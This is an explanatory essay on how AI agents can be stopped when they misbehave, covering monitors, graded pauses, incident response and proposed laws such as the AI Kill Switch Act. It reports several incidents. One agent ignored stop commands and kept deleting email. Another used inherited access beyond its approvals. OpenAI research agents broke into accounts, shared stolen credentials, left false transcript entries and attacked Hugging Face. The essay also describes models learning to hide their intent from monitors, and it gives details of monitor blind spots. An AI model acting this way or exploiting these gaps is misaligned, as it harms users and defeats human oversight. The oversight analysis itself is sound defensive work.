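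Like disaster inquiries, these public reports mostly leave out the cases that ended well, so they can't show how often agents get out of control. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between the counts. The individual cases are more useful because they show how a stop can fail.

In one incident, a director of alignment research at Meta saw an agent begin deleting her email. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Her stop commands went through the same channel as her ordinary instructions, so they depended on the agent obeying them. A reliable stop has to work whether or not the agent cooperates, so it must act on the program that executes the agent's commands or on the agent's access to other systems.

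Approval steps can also be missing where they matter most. A financial company's agent exported 45,000 customer records with no approval step between the request and the export, and the company's log recorded the export only after the data had left. Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a fault, which let it make a change that normally needed two people's approval. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China then went offline for about 13 hours. Two-person approval works only if the agent can't use the authority of someone who is supposed to check it.

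### A graded response

Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between letting an agent run freely and shutting it down. Some products already offer a range of controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one product, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. An operator still has to decide which of these to use for each alarm and how much of that decision to leave to software.

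The break-even rule for closing a bridge is a reasonable starting point. If wrongly blocking one command costs $1 in repeated work and a deleted database costs $100,000, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of deletion exceeds 1 in 100,000. Shutting down a model that thousands of people use needs much stronger evidence. The table below combines the cost of a false stop with how quickly the harm occurs and whether it can be undone.

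| Response | Speed of harm | Reversibility | Cost of a false stop | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Seconds | Permanent, such as deleting backups | Minutes of one agent's work | Software; people review a log later |
| Pause a task | Seconds to minutes | Uncertain, or costly to undo | Hours of one agent's work | Software pauses; a user or responder resumes |
| Stop a class of runs | Minutes to hours, with several agents behaving alike | Hard to undo once it spreads | A delayed test or training run | A responder within 30 minutes; software if nobody answers |
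| Shut down a model | Hours to days, or likely to recur after a restart | Severe and lasting | Lost service for all users, or weeks of research | Senior staff named in advance, after the affected runs have stopped |

A monitor does not need to stop harm that is small and easy to undo, such as an agent reformatting the wrong document in a folder with saved versions. Google's delayed review is enough for such cases. If the folder has no saved versions, the same mistake belongs in the first row.

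The smaller stops also give people time to consider the larger ones. If software has already paused the suspicious runs, senior staff can take a day to decide whether to withdraw the model while the agents stay inactive. This works only if the agents have not already started programs elsewhere or shared passwords, because a pause would not stop those programs or revoke those passwords.

The alarm of 27 June belonged in the third row, because several agents that should have been working alone were using a shared repository. By the time OpenAI understood that the research model had learned this behaviour in training, the fourth row applied, since a restart would have brought the behaviour back.

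Stopping a whole class of runs also requires software that can find them. In July, OpenAI did not fully block new ExploitGym runs until the day after the alarm. It has since been developing a tool to halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task. A company should build such a tool and practice using it before an incident, because otherwise its staff won't be able to stop a class of runs quickly.

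If an agent's work is dangerous to interrupt, the operator has to choose a safe stopping point before applying the table.

### When to resume

An agent's errors tend to come in clusters, which affects how soon it should get its freedom back. If an agent misreads a file, it may make a wrong change and then misinterpret the result of that change. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe this with a model that researchers also use for other events that come in clusters. In a simple version, each past error adds to the current error rate, and its effect fades with time:

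error rate now = baseline + sum of *a* × e^(−*b* × time since each past error)

Here *a* is the increase in the error rate just after an error, and *b* sets how fast it fades. Suppose an agent normally makes one error in ten hours, or 0.1 an hour. An error adds 0.4 to this rate, and the increase halves every hour. The rate is 0.5 just after the error, 0.3 after one hour and 0.15 after three. If a responder resumes the task immediately, another error is five times as likely as usual.

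Yan and colleagues found that knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of later ones, both in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and in 950 runs of a test in which agents face conflicting goals. They call this analysis exploratory, partly because the labels for errors in the coding sessions were provisional. They then simulated a supervisor who could hand a project to an AI system and take it back. A learned policy for switching control between the two did better than leaving either in charge throughout, but the researchers had chosen the simulation's rules themselves.

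This supports lowering the alarm threshold for a while after an error, and keeping a person involved until the agent has worked without trouble for some time. Similarly, the Bingham Canyon mine waits for 24 hours of steady movement before lowering an alert level. Time the agent spends paused shouldn't count towards its trouble-free period, however, because a stopped agent makes no errors and its misleading notes are still there when it resumes. Responders should correct those notes or restart the task from a point before the error.

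Yan and colleagues assume in their model that the supervisor sees each error promptly. They point out that if detection is delayed, errors can accumulate before anyone takes over, which may make continuous supervision more valuable.

### Which alarms should page a person

Blocking an action and paging a person need different thresholds. Suppose a company's agents perform a million actions a day, the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, and each false block costs a dollar. The total is $1,000 a day, which may be worth paying to prevent a disaster. But if each false block also paged a responder, the pager would go off about every minute and a half, and responders would soon stop taking it seriously.

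At Bingham Canyon, engineers receive alarms before the plan requires a costly halt to mining. With AI agents it can make sense to reverse this order, because the smallest stop is often cheaper than a person's attention. Software can block many doubtful actions and page someone only when a block is not enough, for instance when

- the action would have crossed a critical security boundary;
- the same agent keeps trying after a block;
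- several agents behave in the same suspicious way; or
- the monitor itself has stopped working.

The last of these follows the mine's practice of treating a loss of monitoring as seriously as an expected collapse. Software should also pause high-risk runs when monitoring is lost, because an agent could otherwise do harm while the responder is still looking for the fault.

A second layer of software can filter a monitor's alarms so that fewer reach people. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the internal activity it read, and a second stage removed 95% of those flags, leaving about 50 for every 100,000 pieces of activity. But a filter can also discard true alarms. When Anthropic planted five records of misbehaviour in a day's activity, the second stage passed on four. In real use, it discarded the first stage's flags on two cases in which a model had accidentally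 deleted many jobs from Anthropic's computers. Anthropic thinks this probably happened because the second stage concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

The deletions also show why an alarm shouldn't count as false merely because the agent meant no harm. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events Google's prototype flagged did not come from hostile intent. Often the agent had misunderstood the task or been too eager to finish it. The user loses the data whether or not the agent meant harm. Intent matters later, when the company decides whether to correct an instruction or retrain the model.

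### What monitoring and false stops cost

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between types of work. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore run about 17% fewer agents, because each one would need 1.2 times as much computing power. That is a substantial reduction for a laboratory that is short of chips, but OpenAI accepted it after monitoring that used less computing power had missed an incident.

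Monitoring only a sample of runs costs less. If monitors read a random quarter of all runs, they would probably notice a problem that affected many agents. With ten misbehaving agents, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. But three-quarters of the agents could act unchecked, so sampling is useful for finding patterns but can't be relied on to block a single destructive command. OpenAI's system instead reduces costs by using the expensive monitors only on what the small detectors flag.

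False stops affect users as well as the company. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work that seems unrelated to security. According to OpenAI's developer guide, there is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If each hour of work has a 1% chance of a false stop, a ten-hour task has about a 10% chance of being interrupted, and a 100-hour task has a 63% chance. Saving progress regularly and letting a person resume the task would make each false stop much less disruptive, so the monitor could use a more sensitive threshold for the same total disruption.

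Stopping whole classes of work costs the most. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and strengthening the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Neither company has published a figure for the cost, but OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays". Both companies used the time to repair their systems, so the pauses cost less than the same weeks spent idle would have.

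### Agents can react to being monitored

When a slope triggers fewer alarms at the same threshold, it is probably moving less, but when AI agents trigger fewer alarms, they may be either behaving better or getting better at hiding what they do.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and researchers penalised the model in training for "bad thoughts". Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model learned to hide its intent, which made its reasoning less useful for monitoring. For this reason, OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on its models' reasoning.

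Keeping a model's written reasoning out of training is difficult. Anthropic also tries to do this, but found in spring 2026 that faulty settings had caused some runs to use the reasoning. Written reasoning can also omit a model's real motives even when it is kept out of training. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

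An automatic stop can act as a penalty. If a stopped run earns a low score in training, the model learns to avoid being stopped, and evading the monitor may be easier than giving up cheating. Anthropic modified the training version of its classifier to avoid rewarding evasion, but does not explain how. A company could exclude stopped runs from training, but training would still reward any cheating that the monitor missed.

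An agent can also react within a single task by looking for another way to do what the software has just blocked. OpenAI tested this by refusing an action and recording whether the model stopped, looked for a safer alternative, tried a similar command or tried to get round the check. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get round it. In a separate test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These results are encouraging for Astra, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. That is a good reason to end or pause a task after a serious block, as Anthropic does, instead of letting the agent try again.

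Thresholds therefore go out of date faster than they do at a mine. Data from the 15 collapses at Telfer remain useful as long as the rock is the same, but a monitor that worked on one AI model may miss the same behaviour in the next. Operators need to retest the monitor with each new model, and after any training that could have taught the model about the monitor. Google's plan allows for this by tying the type of monitoring to how well a model can evade detection. Shah and Flynn expect to rely on the agent's behaviour, and perhaps on inspecting the model's inner workings, once reading the agent's reasoning is no longer enough.

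Limits on an agent's actions depend less on what the agent reveals than monitoring its reasoning does. An agent can leave its plan to delete a backup out of its reasoning, but it still has to send the deletion command. Software can require a second person's approval for every such command, regardless of why the agent sent it.

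## Who can intervene when an AI operator is slow or compromised

Monitors, default pauses and approval steps help only if the company that runs them is able and willing to use them. When it isn't, someone else has to step in, and who that should be depends on the reason.

### Five kinds of failure

Some operators have too few people to keep up with their alarms. If four alarms arrive every hour and each takes 20 minutes to check, a single responder receives 80 minutes of work an hour. After six hours the responder is two hours behind and can't meet a half-hour deadline, despite working the whole time.

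Others are under commercial pressure. The alarm reaches the right person in time, but that person would lose by stopping the work. The company may also gain by continuing when it should pause, because it may not have to pay for all the harm its agents do. In the earlier example of a $100,000 pause and a $50 million attack, pausing was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 0.2%. If the company expects to pay only $1 million of the damage, pausing is in its own interest only if that chance is above 10%. Calling a deputy won't help, since the deputy works for the same company.

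An *insider* is an employee who misuses real authority, for instance by switching off a monitor while copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An *intruder* with stolen staff credentials can do the same and looks the same in an access log. The company can cancel stolen credentials once it notices the theft, but an insider it still trusts can ask for new ones. An intruder may also be an AI agent, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

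Finally, an honest, well-staffed response team can still make the wrong decision if the logs are false or if the team relies on the AI system's own account of its actions.

| Problem | What helps inside the company | What outsiders can add |
|---|---|---|
| Too few responders | Deputies, time limits, software that pauses when nobody answers | Little during an incident; staffing rules beforehand |
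| Commercial pressure | A decision-maker whose pay doesn't depend on the release | Liability, publicity, an order to stop |
| Insider | Two-person approval; logs that one employee can't edit | A confidential channel for colleagues who notice |
| Intruder with staff credentials | Quick cancellation; approval from a second device | Warnings from victims and cloud providers |
| False records | A second record, kept elsewhere | An independent look at the raw evidence |

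These problems can occur together. At OpenAI in 2026, executives put the schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring, agents broke into internal accounts, and some transcripts contained false entries.

### Separating powers inside the company

Calling deputies uses up the time allowed for a response. If each person has ten minutes to answer before the call moves to the next, three unanswered calls use up a half-hour limit and leave no time to check the alarm. A company with few responders should therefore let software pause the activity after the first unanswered call and keep calling people to decide what happens next.

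One person should be enough to pause a run, but people who have the right to stop something may not use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Anyone was allowed to press the button, but no one was responsible for doing so. An AI company therefore needs a named person on each shift who must decide whether to pause a run, as well as a general right to pause it.

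Disabling a monitor, raising its threshold or restarting after a serious incident should require two people's approval, because a mistake or betrayal in any of these decisions leaves everyone else unprotected. The second approver has to be independent of the first. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance each year of stealing a given engineer's credentials. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both approvers' credentials is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If the company keeps both sets in one password store, and half of the intruders who get one also get the other, the chance is 1%, which is 25 times higher. For the same reason, each approver should confirm on a separate physical device.

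Two engineers who use separate devices but report to the same manager may both approve a restart because the manager wants it. To guard against this kind of commercial pressure, the second approver should come from a team that isn't responsible for the release date.

A two-person rule can be a nuisance when a faulty monitor blocks everything in the middle of the night. In that case, one engineer could be allowed to switch the monitor off alone, provided that this also pauses the high-risk runs it covered.

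The alarm also needs a channel that the monitored system can't reach. Its accounts, network and passwords should be separate from those of the machines that run the agents. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for a security tool's sensors. The monitor can send a short signal every minute to a separate system, which pages someone if the signal stops for five minutes. This catches a monitor that has stopped, but not one that an intruder has altered to report that all is well. To detect that, staff can occasionally stage a harmless fake attack and check whether the alarm arrives.

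Boards of directors meet too rarely to respond to an alarm, but they can decide in advance who may stop what, and they can hear from the head of safety without the executives responsible for a release present. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring wrote to executives. A direct channel to the board would have given them a second place to raise their concerns.

In 2024 OpenAI announced that a safety committee of its board could delay a model's release. That addresses commercial pressure to release a model, but in July 2026 the research model caused damage during a test, before any release. A board could also require its own approval for restarts after serious incidents. But directors, like the review boards for tailings dams, know only what others tell them.

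### When the records may be false

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that a company spend the first six hours preserving evidence before anyone settles on an explanation. Staff would secure the logs, record which versions of the model and the test were running, and pause access to the model where possible. The company would then write a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences and ranks the competing explanations. It would not certify its own account as final, and an independent evaluator with access to the evidence would challenge that account. Public officials would decide on measures whose burdens fall on society.

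Xiyue calls this an early-stage proposal, and no company is known to have tried it. Its first step addresses a problem that arose on 5 July, when OpenAI rebuilt its software repository and erased the agents' messages there. Wiping a machine is often the quickest way to stop an attacker, so a company needs to be able to copy the machine's contents first. If copying would take too long, stopping the harm should take priority.

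A preserved log may still be false, so responders need a second record from a machine that the agent can't write to, such as a cloud provider's list of network connections. If the agent's transcript contains no outside connections and the provider's list contains 30, somebody has to explain the difference before the run resumes. Hugging Face's own investigation had found one of OpenAI's server names, a record that no agent at OpenAI could have deleted.

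Asking the model what it did can produce useful leads, but responders should check each one against other evidence. They should also check the findings when they use a copy of the suspect model to read the logs, as the outside investigators of the July incident had to do. Perez had models from two rival laboratories independently classify about 1,400 AI incidents under rules fixed beforehand. An incident team could have models classify its transcripts in a similar way and have people read the cases on which the models disagree. Models trained on similar text may still make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a separate log.

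The absence of an alarm isn't strong evidence that nothing is wrong, either. Axios reports on a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks it had designed for the test. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time, though they may have been harder to spot than ordinary misbehaviour. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about, some of which now have fixes. This is good evidence that outsiders with access can find what a company's own staff have missed.

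### What outsiders may see, publish and order

Access lets outsiders look at evidence inside the company, reporting requires the company to send them some of it, and the power to stop lets them halt a model against the company's wishes. An outsider may have one of these without the others, but debates about AI oversight often fail to distinguish them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, describes the closest access outside evaluators have had so far. Six METR staff can see much of what Anthropic's own employees can, which the company compares to having examiners work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,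 but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These assessors are best placed to notice commercial pressure or a false account, because they can compare what the company publishes with what its staff know. They would do little to fix understaffing, because six people can't answer a large company's alarms, and if they tried they would soon be judging their own work. OpenAI's right to ask for delays matters most in an emergency, when a report that comes a month late may be useless.

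Both arrangements also depend on the company's consent. A coalition of organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders, published in September by the advocacy group ARI (2026), that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition asked Congress for mandatory audits and binding standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

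State AI laws create duties to report, assess and disclose, as Perez points out, but they don't let anyone halt a running system. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

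Neither deadline would have sped up disclosure in July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. A 72-hour deadline would have run until 23 July and a 15-day one until 4 August. The incident may also have been too minor to count under either law. A reporting duty would have helped more if it had covered the alarm of 27 June, when agents were scanning a network and nobody had yet been hurt.

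The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the parties in the table below. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a model already on the European market, but it is less clear how far they cover a research model that a company uses only in its own tests.

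| Party | May see | May publish | May order |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Its own reports, with narrow redactions | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Documents and the model itself | Limited by rules on trade secrets | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
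| California (SB 53) | Incident reports | Anonymised summaries | No shutdown; the state can seek fines |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Incident reports | Annual reports | No shutdown; the state can seek fines |

Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, but whether a break-in counts as one is open to interpretation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU's code of practice and the Commission's guidance are the most authoritative interpretations short of a court ruling, although neither is binding. The Commission includes cybersecurity breaches, which LawAI finds convincing because reporting is meant to tell governments about risks that only the companies can see.

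### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The United States has already forced a company to withdraw AI models, using export-control law, which was written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

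Anthropic confirmed the directive in a public statement the same day. The often repeated figure of 90 minutes, the time the company had to take Fable down, comes from an Axios report of 13 June that Perez cites. The government ordered a restriction on foreigners, so accounts that say it directly ordered the models shut down are slightly wrong, though the effect was the same.

The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and the directive remains unpublished. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The company then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and access returned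 in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

The speed of the response in this episode is encouraging, because a large company can evidently withdraw a model within hours. Outsiders can't see the evidence, so it is hard for them to assess the company's judgement. The staged return is worth copying. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how a system should come back into use.

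### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government an explicit power of this kind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, H.R. 9917) applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million to rent.

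The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. They would also have to report a *covered incident* within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

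Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

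None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The exception makes sense because developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without triggering a federal order. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, and lawyers could disagree about whether the test ended when the agents escaped onto the internet. The bill also defines the companies it covers by the systems they offer to others, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

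The June episode doesn't fit the bill's triggers any better. Someone had bypassed Anthropic's safeguards, but the model had not pursued a goal of its own or hidden anything, and nobody had shown any damage. Yet the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as addressing the problems behind both incidents. The sponsors need to rewrite the triggers if they want the bill to address those problems.

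The Secretary also cannot order anything until an incident has occurred. Under the same rule, mine operators would evacuate workers only after the first rocks had fallen.

The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $20 million a day, and the penalty for other violations would be up to $2 million a day. For a company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue, $20 million is a fifth of one day's revenue. If the shutdown would cost the company more than $20 million a day, the fine alone gives it no financial reason to comply. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which is probably the more serious threat.

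Perez's data support the duty to build a stop more than the power to order one. Of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept for analysis, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical means for physical harms and AI agents. An official who orders a company to stop its agents achieves nothing if the company has no way to stop them. The percentages are rough because language models classified the incidents, which come from a public database.

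Congress has not passed the bill. In a 6 August interview, Lieu called for its passage before the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy planned a separate bill on shutdown mechanisms, but senators in both parties expected no movement on AI legislation (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

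### The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and California

Two newer federal proposals would give the power to the Commerce Department. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared at about the same time. Hashim and colleagues compare the two and consider the SAFE AI Act stronger.

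| | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| When | After a covered incident | Before release, or in an emergency | Before release |
| Source of evidence | Company reports, subpoenas and inspections | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
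| Main effect | Slows or shuts down a running system | Blocks a release or halts a dangerous model | No release without approval |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, not passed | Discussion draft | Proposed, not passed |

Of these, only SAFE combines access with the power to stop. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, so they might have examined OpenAI's research model before July. MONITOR's approval step would come too late to prevent harm during testing. Both SAFE and MONITOR would let states keep stronger laws.

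SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would directly affect the commercial pressure they face. For the company that expected to pay only $1 million of a $50 million loss, full liability would lower the break-even chance of an attack from 10% to 0.2%, without requiring a government official to be present. Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, or when nobody can trace the attack.

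According to Hashim and colleagues, emergency orders under SAFE would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model without the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence.

California may act sooner. In November a panel recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

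Both proposals are vague about what would justify an order. SAFE's sponsors refer to "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and California's panel refers to an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, objects that these phrases require judgement and can't be measured. Officials could write a trigger action response plan, as mines do. They might send an inspector within the hour if an AI agent reached an outside company's systems, and issue an order if an AI company failed to pause within an hour of a confirmed alarm. Officials would still need some discretion, because nobody can list every danger in advance.

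Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that under OpenAI's June blueprint a government evaluator would test models but couldn't block them, and a developer could release a model if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's proposal would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Those thresholds are five to ten times the ones in the Kill Switch Act, and the attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen well short of either set.

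### Objections to an outside power

A government could use a shutdown power wrongly, or to punish a company it dislikes. The June directive illustrates the risk, whatever its motive, because the company had to act within 90 minutes and waited 19 days for a full return to service. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

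Keeping the order in force during an appeal is reasonable, since suspending it would let a dangerous model run in the meantime. But an appeal takes far longer than the five-minute check of the Zermatt road. A fairer law would make an emergency order expire after a few days unless officials showed a judge their evidence, and would require them to publish their reasons with technical details removed. The bill provides for a report to Congress but sets no date for it.

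Perez argues that the law must also assign responsibility when a stop fails, comes too late or is wrongful. The Kill Switch Act penalises companies that disobey an order, but it does not compensate companies that obey a mistaken one. Compensation would make officials more careful but might also make them too slow, so it should perhaps apply only when they had no reasonable grounds for the order.

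A shutdown would also hurt customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that businesses could lose a system they depend on without notice, and advises them to have another model ready. Under the bill, the government would consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and lesser measures such as slowing a model or moving users to an earlier version. If withdrawing a model costs its users $50 million a day, and switching to its predecessor avoids nine-tenths of that loss, the cost falls to $5 million a day. A danger one-tenth as likely would then justify the stop. Switching doesn't help if the predecessor has the same fault, as OpenAI found when it had to shut down models related to its research model as well.

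An attacker might seize the stop mechanism or forge an order. A company with 90 minutes to obey has a strong incentive to act before checking who sent the order. The government and the company can agree in advance on how to authenticate orders, including a call back to a known number. The mechanism should only be able to stop a model, so that whoever captures it can't copy or alter the model. Concentrating the power in one place increases the danger. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from a Washington think tank for AI chips that would need valid authorisation to run. Such chips could stop a rogue system anywhere, but an attacker who disabled the authorisation service could also stop everyone else's systems.

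Officials will also usually be slower than the operator. In July, agents shared Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after obtaining them. A cabinet secretary who has to consult two other senior officials won't decide in that time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, set up in advance and easy to reset, and deliberate, authorised escalation when an AI system intentionally works against human control.

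An outside body's power to intervene is more useful when the operator has had time to act and hasn't. OpenAI's agents set off an alarm two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and the company restarted its tests four days before the attack. A regulator who knew about the shared message board could have required a pause at either point. No regulator knew, so without access or reporting, the power to require a pause would have made no difference.

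The hardest objection to answer is that there may be no single place to shut a model down. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers. Perez would give governments emergency authority over developers and the infrastructure that models run on, such as cloud services. Gruetzemacher considers cutting networks or even electricity in the most extreme cases, but acknowledges that this could itself cause a catastrophe. He also warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices, in which case restoring service too early would restart the emergency.

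Most stops would be far less drastic. A developer that hosts its own model can cut off every user at once, as Anthropic did in June. If anyone can download the weights, an order to the developer doesn't affect the copies already in use. Officials could then ask cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but they would have no practical way to find a copy on a privately owned computer.
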